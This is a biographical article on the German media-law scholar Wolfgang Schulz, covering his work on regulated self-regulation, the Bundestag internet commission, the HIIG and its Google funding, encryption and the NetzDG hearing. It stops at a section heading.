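# Wolfgang Schulz: A Career in Media Law, Internet Research and Policy Advice

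## Legal training and early work at the Hans-Bredow-Institut, to 2009

Wolfgang Schulz is a German legal scholar who works on media law, freedom of communication and internet regulation. As of 2026, he chairs the board of directors of the Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI), a media research institute in Hamburg, and is one of its two scientific directors. He also holds a chair in media law and public law at the University of Hamburg and a UNESCO Chair on freedom of communication and information, and he is a research director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. His profiles at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (*Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*) and HIIG (*Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr*) both list intermediaries as a focus of his research. Intermediaries are services, such as search engines and social networks, that carry or rank what other people publish.

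Schulz, born in 1963, studied law and journalism in Hamburg. From 1997 he taught the optional specialism in information and communication at the university's law faculty, and in January 2000 he joined the state office for legal examinations. His early work mostly concerned broadcasters, which choose their own programmes and are responsible for them. *Wolfgang Schulz* (2015), a profile hosted by the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research centre, lists the portrayal of violence in the media, digital television and the law of journalism among his subjects.

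### The institute

The University of Hamburg and Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk, then the public broadcaster for north-west Germany, set up the HBI on 30 May 1950 as a foundation under civil law. It is named after Hans Bredow, who had been broadcasting commissioner in the Weimar Republic. The HBI is what German universities call an *An-Institut*, which the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Our mission statement* explains as legally independent but connected to the university in many ways. The board of directors runs the institute and decides what it researches. A board of trustees supervises the directors, and its members come from ministries, the university, public broadcasters, a media regulator and Reporters Without Borders.

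Until 1998 the institute had one academic director at a time. The first three were a historian, an educationalist and a sociologist, followed by the lawyer Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem from 1979 to 1995 and then a political scientist. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *History of the Institute* credits Hoffmann-Riem with supporting the combination of legal and social research that made the HBI a sought-after adviser when Germany admitted private broadcasters in the 1980s. In the summer of 1998 a directorate replaced the single director so that media law and communication research would both be represented. Hoffmann-Riem sat on it until December 1999, when he became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court.

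Schulz's first posts at the HBI were deputy managing director and head of its work on media and telecommunications law. In July 2001 he joined the directorate alongside the communication scholar Uwe Hasebrink, and he has remained on it since. The institute took its present name, Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut, at the start of 2019, when it joined the Leibniz Association, a group of research institutes that the federal government and the states fund together. Until then Hamburg had paid all of the institute's state funding. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Hans-Bredow-Institut admitted into Leibniz Association* (2019), the federal government would pay 50 percent, Hamburg 38 percent and the other states the rest.

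Schulz and Hoffmann-Riem have two documented links, but neither these nor the dates above show that Hoffmann-Riem was his teacher. The two men published a book on convergence and regulation in 2000 with Thorsten Held, a colleague at the HBI. The idea that occupied Schulz for much of the following decade, "regulated self-regulation", came into German legal debate through Hoffmann-Riem, as Schulz and Held (2002) acknowledge in *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens*.

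### The dissertation

Schulz took his doctorate at Hamburg in 1998 with the thesis *Gewährleistung kommunikativer Chancengleichheit als Freiheitsverwirklichung*, roughly "guaranteeing equal opportunity to communicate as the realisation of freedom". Nomos published it the same year, at 216 pages. The German National Library has digitised only the table of contents. It catalogues the thesis under media freedom, legal philosophy and institutional guarantee, the doctrine that a constitution can protect an institution, such as a free press, as well as individual claims. These subject headings, the title and the related constitutional doctrine are the best guide to the thesis.

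Schulz's title presents securing equal opportunity to communicate as (*als*) the realisation of freedom, rather than in conflict with it. The common view is that equality and freedom do conflict in this area. On that view, media freedom protects publishers and broadcasters from the state, so a law that makes a broadcaster leave room for other voices increases equality but restricts freedom.

Hoffmann-Riem sets out the doctrine that would support this. Freedom of communication gives each person a right against the state, and it also gives the state the task of shaping the legal order so that everyone can really use that freedom, both for their own development and to take part in politics. He thinks the move to an information society has shown that individual rights alone do not achieve this, and that the people who most need the law's protection are those with little power. If a handful of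 companies own every channel through which a citizen could reach the public, she can't do much with her right, even though no official has silenced her. A law that opens one of those channels lets her use it. Equal opportunity in this sense means access, without any guarantee of an equal audience.

A government with a duty to make public communication fair could use that duty as a pretext to meddle in it, even though public communication is supposed to keep governments in check. German constitutional law addresses this danger through the principle of distance from the state (*Staatsferne*). The state may set the framework for the media and public communication, but it must not control them or interfere with what people say. This raises the practical question of who should apply the rules, which Schulz worked on in the early 2000s through the protection of children from harmful media.

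### Youth protection as a worked example

The German constitution gives the state a duty to protect minors from harmful influences. It also forbids censorship and protects adults' freedom to inform themselves. So the state has to ensure that minors are protected, but its officials should judge programmes no more than necessary.

Schulz and Held sort the possible rules into three groups. The state must make some rules itself, such as the outright ban on programmes that violate human dignity. It may not make others, such as rules on good taste in television, which only voluntary self-regulation can deal with. The third group covers a large area that the state may regulate but need not regulate alone. Co-regulation belongs in this group. An industry body sets or applies the rules within a legal framework that the state supervises.

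In March 2002 the heads of the German state governments approved the outline of such a system, which they had negotiated with the federal government, for broadcasting and online media together. It ran in four steps:

1. **Recognition.** An industry's self-regulation body needs the approval of a new supervisory commission, the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM). To get it, the body must have independent and competent examiners, proper funding from the companies, and rules that can protect minors in practice, including a duty on members to submit relevant content. Approval lasts for a limited period.
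2. **Classification.** The body decides which content could harm minors and what the company must do about it, for instance broadcast it late at night or put it behind an access control.
3. **Review.** The KJM checks the body's decisions but allows it a margin of judgement. If the body fails at its job, the KJM can withdraw approval.
4. **Sanctions.** The authorities check what companies actually showed. A company that followed the body's decision can expect leniency or no penalty at all.

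Before the reform, a broadcaster that wanted to show an old film earlier in the evening than its outdated cinema rating allowed needed an exception from the state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasting. The authorities only had to consider the industry's opinion. Under the new plan, the industry body could decide, and the broadcaster could rely on its decision. Schulz and Held call this deregulation for broadcasting. The states wrote the scheme into a treaty among themselves, which took effect in 2003.

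### The studies of regulated self-regulation

Schulz and Held had been studying such arrangements for the Federal Government Commissioner for Culture and the Media. Their interim report, *Regulated self-regulation as a form of modern government*, came out in October 2001, and the final report in May 2002. Schulz and Held define regulated self-regulation as self-regulation that fits into a framework set by the state or rests on a legal basis. They admit that the term is unwieldy, but they chose it because people used "co-regulation" in too many ways. In a publication of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), for example, co-regulation means joint institutions of state and industry, while regulated self-regulation means that the state structures the process and then stays out. Schulz and Held's definition covers both arrangements, and for most purposes the two terms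 are interchangeable.

Their case begins with the weaknesses of ordinary command and control. The state often knows less about an industry than the companies do. Orders that ignore a company's interests provoke resistance or evasion, and a global company can move to a friendlier jurisdiction. Nor can a law compel anyone to show initiative. But the report does not recommend self-regulation everywhere. It works best, they conclude, when three things hold:

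- the goal is not so fundamental that the public expects the state itself to enforce it;
- the companies' interests overlap at least in part;
- something stands in the way of direct state control, such as rapid change, a lack of information, or the constitutional distance between state and broadcasting.

Youth protection does well on this test, but telecommunications often fails it. In Australia, self-regulation broke down over interconnection, the terms on which rival telephone networks link up, because the companies wanted opposite things.

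Australia was the main case study, based on documents and interviews with 18 experts. Industry associations there write codes, which take effect only once the regulator has registered them. A viewer who objects to a programme complains to the broadcaster first and can then go to the regulator. If breaches are repeated, the regulator can make the code a condition of that broadcaster's licence or replace the code with binding state rules. One of the Australian experts said of the system that "nothing has been given away".

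In a British example that went further, the self-regulatory body for premium-rate telephone services could fine providers and bar them from the market. The telecommunications regulator gave it this power by requiring network operators, through their licences, to write the body's code into their contracts with providers. An operator could then cut off a provider that broke the code, or deduct the fine from the call charges it had collected on that provider's behalf. Enforcement therefore fell to the company between the provider and the caller, a position that intermediaries also occupy on the internet.

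Schulz and Held used these cases to assemble a toolbox of 14 instruments and three models for combining them. In the code model, as in Australia, the state registers the rules. In the certification model, as in the German plan, the state approves the organisation. In the supervision model, the state helps companies audit themselves, as the British data protection authority did with a manual setting out its own criteria for checking them.

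### Can companies use it to escape responsibility?

The main worry is that companies will accept the freedom without the responsibility. Because its members fund it, an industry body has reasons to be lenient with them. Companies can then use its approval as an excuse. The German plan partly encouraged this, since a company that broke the law while obeying the body might avoid prosecution.

Schulz and Held called the lack of effective sanctions a deadly sin of self-regulation and wanted the state to keep the power to step in when self-regulation failed. The threat had to be credible, and here they drew on the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who found that a regulator with many graded penalties in reserve can usually get its way by gentler means. They criticised the German plan on this point, arguing that if the authorities can only respond to a failing body by withdrawing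 its approval, they will hardly ever do so, and everyone in the industry will know that. They proposed graded sanctions, regular evaluation, a say for child protection groups and a "black sheep" rule, under which a company that repeatedly ignored the body's decisions would lose access to it and have to get its clearances from the KJM.

The harder design problem is how closely the KJM should check the body's decisions. Broadcasters gain nothing by joining if the KJM re-examines every film, but the excuse works if it examines none. They propose that the KJM overturn a single decision only for a procedural fault, missing reasons or an obvious mistake, because a broadcaster must be able to rely on the rest. To judge whether the body as a whole is doing its job, the KJM should review decisions in full, including some picked at random, and poor results should count against the body when its approval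 is at stake.

This is a good answer to the problem of incentives, but the evidence that it works in practice is weaker. When Schulz and Held compared the Australian codes with German law, they found that the two hardly differed in how much they regulated, so an industry can evidently write rules about as demanding as a legislature's. The experts they interviewed thought companies kept to the codes, but the study did not fully check compliance, and Australian broadcasting had no systematic monitoring and depended on complaints. Complaints miss a good deal, since a viewer can't see, for example, that someone paid a journalist for a comment. Schulz and Held also concede that the approach can backfire, since a former telephone monopoly that wants the opposite of what its competitors want can use self-regulation to stall.

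### From the European study to the habilitation

The European Commission then took up the subject, and Schulz led the research. The draft of the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Study on Co-Regulation Measures in the Media Sector* (2006) covers 19 co-regulatory systems in nine EU countries, ten of them for the protection of minors. Four of the 19 are German: minors and broadcasting, minors and the internet, minors and films or video games, and broadcast advertising. The criteria for inclusion were stricter than the 2002 definition. Among other things, a system had to serve a public policy goal, have a legal connection to state regulation and leave the non-state side some discretion, and the state had to use its own resources to influence the outcome. The study also planned an impact assessment, based on documents and an expert survey, which partly addressed the question the earlier report had left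 open.

In *Together they are strong?*, published in a yearbook on children and media, Schulz and Held (2006) presented the comparison of European youth protection to readers outside the legal field. In May 2007, while Germany held the EU Council presidency, it convened media experts in Leipzig. Schulz and Held's volume on the conference deals in part with what self-regulation and co-regulation could do for digital media. Schulz also continued his constitutional work with *Kommentierung zu Art. 10 EMRK und Art. 5 GG* (2008), which annotates the guarantees of free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights and the German Basic Law for a commentary on media law.

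In July 2009 Schulz completed his Habilitation at the Hamburg law faculty. This postdoctoral qualification gives German scholars the right to teach a subject at a university, and his covers public law, media law and legal philosophy. He took up the Hamburg chair in 2011.

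## The Hamburg chair, the Berlin institute and the UNESCO Chair, 2010 to 2016

### The Bundestag's commission of inquiry

On 4 March 2010, eight months after Schulz's habilitation, the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, voted unanimously to set up a commission of inquiry (*Enquete-Kommission*) on "Internet and Digital Society". In such a commission, members of parliament and outside experts study a subject and recommend what parliament should do. This one had 17 of each. The parliamentary groups nominated the experts, and the Social Democrats (SPD) chose Schulz, who belonged to no party.

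At the first meeting Petra Pau, a vice-president of the Bundestag, described the task as pooling knowledge and finding positions the parties could share, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2011). The members divided the work among twelve project groups, showed their full meetings online and let citizens comment on drafts and propose text. They produced 2,000 pages and about 400 recommendations, according to *Deutsche Netzpolitik* (2013), an article from FIfF, an association of German computer professionals.

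Schulz thought the commission had taken on too much. In a November 2012 interview printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schlussbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), he complained that every item in the founding resolution had to have its own chapter. He had hoped to discuss where the internet needs different regulatory strategies from the offline world, but the members only discussed this near the end.

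Schulz chaired the project group on culture, media and the public sphere, which started work only in June 2012. In his foreword to the group's report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Dreizehnter Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission „Internet und digitale Gesellschaft“* (2013), he names intermediaries as one of its main subjects. The report's chapter on platforms is the fullest record of his thinking in these years, since it shortens and updates a study he wrote in 2011 with Stephan Dreyer and Stefanie Hagemeier for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD.

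The chapter starts from equal opportunity to communicate, the idea of his dissertation. The Federal Constitutional Court obliges legislatures to prevent anyone from gaining dominant power over public opinion. German law had pursued this aim by limiting the power of broadcasters. Schulz and his co-authors asked whether that was still enough. In their view, economic or technical power should have as little influence as possible on how far a message spreads, and a company can hold such power without producing content.

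They gave two reasons why a platform might. One is the network effect. The more people use a video site, the more a speaker loses by having to go elsewhere. The other is liability law. A platform that receives a complaint can eliminate its legal risk by deleting the item, so it has reason to write broad terms of use and delete when in doubt. Liability rules can thus lead a platform to remove speech that no court has found unlawful.

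Search engines were a harder case. They select and rank information, as newspapers do, but journalism has professional rules by which people can judge an editor's choices. Nobody had settled what to expect of a search engine, so the law would first have to define what counts as abuse. The chapter's evidence for the power of search engines was rather old. Surveys from 2003 and 2004 had found that more than 70 percent of visits to new websites came through search results.

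The project group agreed on much of this, including many of its recommendations. Its members wanted future liability rules to protect the internet's potential for free debate, and regulators to coordinate better while keeping their separate powers. They agreed unanimously that public broadcasters must be able to do more of their work online as audiences move there. However, the German states are responsible for much of media law, so a federal commission could only make suggestions on many points.

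### His positions on record

In the interview Schulz was most definite about provider liability, the question of when a company is legally responsible for what its users publish. He said the courts were overloaded with such cases and parliament should spell out the rules. From 2016 he worked on the responsibilities of intermediaries again, as chair of a Council of Europe expert committee.

Schulz thought the commission had done best on copyright. The members agreed unanimously to keep copyright's basic principles, including the creator's exclusive rights. They also agreed that other values, such as the advance of knowledge and the social benefits of creativity, deserve equal weight. Schulz called this a paradigm shift. Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist who was deputy chair of the copyright group, also praised the group's report but described problems with the process. The commission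 had first voted unanimously to order an expert study on copyright, then reversed the decision two meetings later. Hofmann attributed the reversal to intervention from outside the commission.

The experts disagreed about whether the protection of minors, the subject of Schulz's earlier work on co-regulation, should rely on legal rules or on teaching people to use media well. He welcomed the compromise in the report, which describes these as separate tasks that should not be treated as alternatives.

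The debate on net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all data alike, depended partly on whether the networks had bottlenecks at all. The members could not always settle this, and Schulz was surprised to find that agreeing on the facts was itself a political decision. He regarded lobbyists as a normal source of information for parliament, but thought parliament relied on them to some extent.

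One remedy Schulz proposed was to involve citizens earlier. He argued that debates about online participation focused too much on voting, when the public could help establish what the problem is and which measures work. Fewer people than expected used the commission's own blogs and forums, but Schulz returned to the "wisdom of crowds" in an article for the weekly *Die Zeit* in April 2013.

### The professorship

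In November 2011, while the commission was still at work, Schulz became professor of media law and public law, including their theoretical foundations, at the University of Hamburg. His profile in *Internet Policy Review*, a journal on internet regulation, describes the post as a joint placement of the university and the HBI, an arrangement in which a professor belongs to the faculty and also works at the research institute. The law faculty's page on him lists his office at the HBI's address.

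During this period, Schulz continued to study what public authorities know. In a 2012 article, he treated regulators' margin of judgement as a problem of knowledge. He had earlier wanted self-regulatory bodies to have such a margin. According to HIIG's list of his publications, he wrote in 2013 about distance from the state as a principle for designing media law.

### The founding of the Berlin institute

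The HIIG began in February 2011, when Eric Schmidt, soon to become Google's executive chairman, announced that the company would support an institute for internet and society in Berlin. The institute did not yet have a name or directors.

The partners followed on 11 July. In a post on Google's European blog, Senges (2011), in *Research Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin*, introduced four directors with their fields:

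| Director | Home institution | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Ingolf Pernice | Humboldt University | Internet and constitutional law |
| Jeanette Hofmann | Social Science Research Center Berlin (WZB) | Internet governance and policy |
| Thomas Schildhauer | Berlin University of the Arts | Internet-based innovation |
| Wolfgang Schulz | HBI | Media governance |

"Media governance" covers all the ways of setting rules for media, including law, industry codes and companies' own rules, so it suited Schulz, who had spent years on co-regulation. He and Hofmann already knew each other from the Bundestag's commission, where both were experts.

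The three Berlin institutions founded the HIIG and became its shareholders. The HBI joined as a cooperation partner, supplying a director without being a shareholder. The Associated Press' *Google to open research institute* (2011) reported that Google would pay €4.5 million for the first three years, after which the institute would look for other sponsors.

The institute opened on 25 October 2011 at Humboldt University, before about 500 guests, and a three-day academic symposium followed. According to the media scholar Axel Bruns (2011), who published notes on the directors' opening statements as *An Emerging Research Agenda on Internet and Society*, Schulz argued that people were understanding the internet through old models, with media regulators treating it as a new form of cable television and print publishers treating it as an online newspaper. He thought online content was often different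 enough to need other legal processes.

A cable network has a limited number of channels, so regulators can ask who gets one. On the internet almost anyone can publish, but the order of search results or a platform's terms of use may determine whether anyone sees it. A regulator who looks only for a shortage of channels would miss this power. Schulz did not want to drop the old questions altogether, though. He asked what part online media play in democracy compared with older media, and how power in society might shift as a result.

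Schulz most likely started as a director some months before his formal appointment, which his CVs date to February 2012. Google presented him as one of the four directors in July 2011, and a photograph from the opening shows him with the other three under that title. Senges also wrote that July that contracts still had to be finalised. It is therefore fair to count Schulz as a founding director.

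### Google's money and the institute's independence

The institute's research covered the business of Google, the company that paid for it. This overlap was especially strong in Schulz's field. Competitors had complained about Google's search engine to the German and European competition authorities in 2010, and the platform chapter he co-wrote discusses those complaints as an example of possible abuse.

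The online magazine Carta made an early sceptical remark when it published the draft mission statement in March 2011. Google wanted the institute to support a "free and open Internet", and Carta (2011) noted that the company had conveniently defined the phrase as well. In the draft, "free" meant few restrictions on content and behaviour. That view is respectable but contested in the debate the institute was supposed to study, and it suits a company that earns money from other people's content.

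At the opening, Google responded to the general worry about its influence by writing on its blog, "This is not a 'Google Institute'", and promising not to interfere with the research. David Drummond, a senior Google executive, added that everyone would be free to use the results. The trade magazine Kommune21 reported both assurances under the headline *Google-Institut eröffnet* ("Google institute opened", 2011).

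The institute's structure matters more than a promise by the funder, which is weak protection on its own. A foundation, the Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft, is the institute's governing body, and a separate non-profit company does the research. Google pays through a funding company of its own. The academic directors set the research agenda and an advisory council reviews it, according to HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute*. The institute also has an ombudsperson for research practice and a committee that examines the ethics of projects.

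However, Google still has a seat on the foundation's founders committee, which appoints the board and advises it on strategy. Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft's *Committees* lists the committee's seven members, including Sabine Frank, who directs government affairs and public policy for Google in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Representatives of the three founding institutions are also members, and Felix Streiter of the Carl Zeiss Foundation is the chair. Schulz sits on the board with Schildhauer and the managing director, Karina Preiss.

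Google has one of seven seats, so it cannot outvote the other members. The person responsible for its relations with governments is still an odd choice for that seat, because the institute studies how governments should regulate such companies. Research directors from the institute run the foundation, which keeps Google's staff out of daily management, but it also means that some of the people responsible for the foundation's affairs are those whose research it supports.

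Researchers may also avoid topics that might annoy the next funder, a subtler risk that remains no matter who sits on the institute's boards. Having more funders would reduce it. The HIIG lists Cisco, KPMG, the Volkswagen Foundation and the trade unions' Hans Böckler Foundation among its later supporters. It also lists public money from federal ministries, the German Research Foundation and the EU. Since 2025 three non-profit foundations, Joachim Herz, Mercator and Science and Democracy, have jointly funded a strategic realignment. The list gives no amounts, so it does not show how much the institute still depends on Google.

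### The UNESCO Chair

Schulz's third new position, a UNESCO Chair, is a cooperation project at a university rather than another professorship. It is led by a chairholder and covers a subject within the remit of UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture. UNESCO started the Chairs programme in 1992 to help universities in different countries work together. The German Commission for UNESCO's *Scientific Research for Sustainable Development* (2017) counted more than 700 institutions in the programme, eleven of them in Germany.

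The University of Hamburg and the HBI set up their UNESCO Chair in Freedom of Communication and Information in February 2014, with Schulz as holder. Some of the work began earlier, with researchers and students from Hamburg, Delhi and Haifa meeting from October 2013, according to *UNESCO Chair on Freedom of Communication and Information* (2023), a listing by Orbicom, a network of UNESCO Chairs in communication. The listing also names Uwe Hasebrink, Schulz's fellow director at the HBI, as a holder, but its description and the German Commission's both name Schulz alone as head. Hasebrink may have shared the role at some point.

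The Chair concentrates on Asia and the Pacific. Its partners include the National Law University in Delhi, the law faculty in Haifa and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's office in Bangkok. In October 2016 it held a symposium on big data with Hong Kong University, followed by a workshop for young researchers from China and Germany.

The Chair and the National Law University periodically run summer schools in Delhi so that young researchers can compare how different legal cultures handle the same question. One took place in March 2017, and another in March 2018 dealt with human rights in cybersecurity. At the 2018 school, Schulz introduced German cybersecurity law and, three days later, spoke about jurisdiction, the problem of which country's law applies online.

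Schulz has also advised the German Commission for UNESCO for many years. He served on its expert committee on communication and information and its advisory board on the diversity of cultural expressions, according to the Berkman Klein Center. He later chaired the expert committee and joined the Commission's board.

### Comparing the rules for intermediaries

Schulz helped to start the Global Network of Internet and Society Research Centers, which had 76 member centres by 2017. These international contacts suited his preferred method, functional comparison, in which a lawyer starts with a practical problem, such as how to deal with unlawful posts, and compares how each country handles it. One country may use a statute and another an industry code, so comparing statutes alone would mislead.

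In February 2015 he and Urs Gasser, then head of Harvard's Berkman Center, published *Governance of Online Intermediaries*, which draws general observations from a series of national case studies. Its main subject is liability, on which Schulz had wanted the Bundestag to act. Gasser and Schulz consider liability in light of how law, technology, social norms and markets interact.

The four belong together because each can change the effect of the others. Suppose two countries both require a platform to delete unlawful posts once it knows of them. The rule will have a different effect where users can easily move to a rival platform than where a single company dominates. It will also work differently if the company uses software to find posts than if it waits for complaints. National case studies are therefore useful, but there are limits to what a legislature can copy from abroad, since a rule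 may owe its success to local conditions.

### Human rights and encryption

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Schulz wrote an essay asking whether the world could move towards a common standard of data privacy. He and Joris van Hoboken of the University of Amsterdam later wrote *Human rights and encryption* (2016), a study for UNESCO's series on internet freedom.

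Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Schulz and van Hoboken treat it as a condition for several human rights. It protects privacy and also free expression, because people such as journalists' sources may not say what they think if they fear that others are listening. Schulz and van Hoboken conclude that states must carefully justify limits on encryption. The study surveys the available techniques and the laws that affect them, compares selected countries and ends with policy recommendations.

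In Germany, one of the cases, politicians discussed a general ban on encrypted communication in the late 1990s because encryption hampers criminal investigations. Such a ban would have affected the secrecy of telecommunications, the general right of personality and, indirectly, every freedom to communicate online. There were strong doubts about whether it would be constitutional and strong worries about its practical effects. In 1999 the federal government decided to promote confidence in encryption instead of restricting it.

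Proposals for a master key, or "backdoor", for the security agencies still kept coming up. Germans also debated more targeted methods, such as software that records a suspect's keystrokes to obtain a password. The difference matters for human rights because a master key weakens protection for everyone who uses the system, while spying on one device mainly affects the suspect and the people they communicate with. But targeted spying is also a serious intrusion, and the German courts have developed constitutional safeguards for it.

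In November 2015 representatives of government and business signed a charter that aimed to make Germany the world's leading place for encryption. The terrorist attacks in Paris that month did not set off a new national debate about restricting encryption, although the interior minister had raised the possibility. In a survey of 1,000 people by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, only 16 percent encrypted their emails in 2014, up from 6 percent in 2013. The German Commission for UNESCO cautions that the sample may not be representative.

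## Advice on platform law and automated decisions, 2016 to 2019

In 2012 Schulz wanted the Bundestag to specify when a platform is liable for its users' posts. From 2016 he worked on the same question for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU and then had 47 member states.

### The committee on internet intermediaries

To prepare a standard, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, gives a temporary group of experts a task and a deadline. The experts write a draft under the supervision of a steering committee. The ministers' deputies then adopt a final text, which may differ from the draft.

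The expert committee on internet intermediaries, MSI-NET, worked from January 2016 to December 2017. Under its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET)* (2015), it was to prepare a draft recommendation on intermediaries and a study of algorithms and human rights. Seven of the 13 members represented governments, and six were independent experts. Companies, campaign groups and other international organisations could attend without a vote.

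At their first meeting, in March 2016, the members elected Schulz as chair. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016), they made Matthias Kettemann, a legal scholar then in Frankfurt, rapporteur for the recommendation, and other members offered to help him. Ben Wagner, who ran a research centre on the internet and human rights, became rapporteur for the algorithms study. The background reading included the comparison of national liability rules that Schulz had published with Urs Gasser. Facebook, Google and Twitter were on the list of participants, but their representatives sent apologies. The meeting ended with a call for the companies to participate more.

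### The hearing on the NetzDG

In May 2017, without waiting for Strasbourg, Germany's governing parties introduced a bill for the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which applied mainly to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. Networks would have to remove "obviously" unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts within seven days. The bill defined unlawful posts by a list of 24 existing criminal offences, including incitement to hatred and insult. A company that failed to run a proper complaints procedure could be fined up to €50 million.

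On 19 June 2017 the Bundestag's legal affairs committee heard ten experts, including Schulz. The *Wortprotokoll der 153. Sitzung* (2017) includes written statements from six of them but not Schulz, so his evidence consists of a short speech and answers to three members.

Ulf Bornemann, a Hamburg prosecutor, argued that the bill would get services to remove unlawful content they knew of, which German law already obliged them to do. It would also give prosecutors a contact in Germany. Without one, they had to ask the United States for legal assistance, which usually took months and came only if the post also threatened violence. Holocaust denial, a crime in Germany, therefore often went unpunished.

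The networks had promised to assess complaints within 24 hours, but monitoring found that YouTube removed 90 percent of probably criminal posts, Facebook 39 percent and Twitter 1 percent. Bernhard Rohleder of the industry association Bitkom objected that the bill was based on some 200 cases, in a country with at least 100 million posts a day. That is little evidence for a law, but the wide gap between YouTube and Twitter suggests that some companies could have done far more.

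Schulz agreed that the problem was real, and he rejected the easy answer that criminal law applies online anyway. Posts spread fast, there are vast numbers of them, and often nobody knows who wrote the original. He thought, however, that the drafters had underestimated three effects of their bill:

- **Free expression.** The bill gave companies reasons to remove posts that might be lawful. It also encouraged them to use software, which at the time could not reliably recognise irony or tell a critical quotation from an endorsement.
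- **Responsibility.** The bill did more than enforce existing rights. It decided who is responsible for what on the internet, and Schulz wanted parliament to discuss that question more broadly.
- **Supervision.** The Federal Office of Justice, which answers to the justice minister, would oversee the companies. Schulz asked how this fitted with distance from the state, even though the office would deal only with systematic failures.

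Rolf Schwartmann, a media lawyer from Cologne, disagreed about supervision because the bill regulated how companies handle complaints, not what people may say. The bill also required a court to rule on whether a post was unlawful before the office could fine a company over it. This answers part of Schulz's worry, but a minister's subordinates would still choose which companies to pursue, and ministers have an interest in what people say about them.

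Schulz's main proposal was co-regulation on the model of youth protection, which would keep the state at a distance and interfere less with the companies. He also wanted:

- a rule on what happens to posts that turn out to be lawful after a quick removal;
- a check on whether every offence on the list justified such an intrusion;
- attention to legal defences as well as the outward elements of an offence;
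- an evaluation of the law's effects on fundamental and human rights.

He said all this should be part of a wider plan that included prosecution of offenders, ombuds offices and support for groups that help victims of hatred.

Tankred Schipanski of the Christian Democrats asked whether co-regulation had proved itself, given what minors could still find online. Schulz replied that it was not a cure-all, but his institute's studies had convinced him that it could be very effective if legislators designed it properly, which meant working out what powers the regulator needed in the background. He doubted that parliament could do this quickly.

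Thomas Jarzombek, from the same party, asked about appeals for people whose posts had been removed. Schulz favoured them, but he warned that the number of cases would be a problem here too and suggested counting only complaints that gave reasons. Platforms generally have no duty to carry anyone's content, so a right to have a post restored could only put the user back where she was before the complaint.

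The committee's chair, Renate Künast of the Greens, asked how staff could spot an obviously unlawful post at all. Schulz compared the task with the "right to be forgotten", under which search engines weigh requests to remove links to personal information. Although data protection authorities thought that system worked, it had led companies to develop their own rules, hierarchies and precedents, which outsiders could not see. Judging speech in context might be even harder.

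### Why a company would delete a lawful joke

Schwartmann's example of a borderline case was the crude poem in which Jan Böhmermann, a television satirist, insulted the Turkish president in 2016. If a user posts a few lines of it with a comment on press freedom, and someone reports the post as a criminal insult, a moderator has to decide whether it is satire, a quotation in a political argument or simply abuse.

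Let *p* be the probability that the post is unlawful, *L* the cost to the company of leaving an unlawful post online, and *R* the cost of removing a lawful one. A company that cares only about cost removes the post when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, that is, when *p* > *R* / (*L* + *R*).

If *L* is 99 times *R*, the company deletes anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being unlawful. The bill raised *L* through fines but did almost nothing to raise *R*, because a user who loses a lawful post can do little to the company. A short deadline makes the problem worse because the moderator has no time to improve the estimate of *p*.

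Under German constitutional law, if two readings of a statement are equally plausible, a court must assume the one that free speech protects. Schulz explained this rule in a 2018 analysis of the NetzDG, which Schulz, Kettemann and Heldt reprinted in *Probleme und Potenziale des NetzDG* (2019). A judge who can't decide between two readings of the poem must therefore let it stand, while a company in the same position has a strong incentive to delete it.

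The arithmetic somewhat exaggerates the danger. The fines were for systematic failures, so one wrong decision about one poem would not trigger them, and networks also lose something when they annoy their users. But the arithmetic does show the purpose of Schulz's proposals. A right to restoration raises *R*, and co-regulation lowers *L* in doubtful cases because a company that follows a recognised body's decision is safe from a fine.

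In another example from his 2018 analysis, right-wing groups had spread a refugee's selfie with Angela Merkel, then chancellor, and falsely linked him to terrorism. A filter that deleted every post combining the picture with the word "terrorist" would also have deleted many posts that criticised the smear. Schulz concluded that whether such a law is proportionate depends on how well software can judge context. Software has improved a great deal since 2018, so by his reasoning this objection is weaker now, although a post's context often includes things the company does not know.

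### What became of the law

The coalition passed the bill before the summer recess, and it applied in full from January 2018. Parliament dropped the offences that protect the state's reputation and a specific duty to stop similar content from being uploaded again. It let companies refer difficult cases to a self-regulatory body, but it did not copy the youth protection model. By May 2018 the industry had not used this option. By April the Federal Office of Justice had received about 400 submissions about poor handling of complaints but had not imposed a fine.

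Schulz also thought the law probably broke EU rules. The e-Commerce Directive, which then governed platform liability, required a host to act "expeditiously" once it knew of unlawful content. If each country set its own deadline in hours, the common market the directive was meant to create would break up. The directive also leaves supervision mainly to the country where a company is based.

The federal government's 2020 evaluation of the NetzDG found no sign that networks systematically deleted too much. This counts less against the stronger predictions from 2017 than it seems to, because the reports that the law required from companies covered complaints, removals and response times, but not how many of the removed posts were lawful. In 2021 parliament gave users a procedure for asking a network to reconsider its decision, a remedy close to the one Schulz had called for. The EU's Digital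 Services Act (DSA) replaced most of the NetzDG in 2024.

The NetzDG did not define fake news, so it applied to a false story only if spreading the story was already a crime. Schulz wrote about misinformation separately in a 2019 paper for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

### The recommendation of 2018

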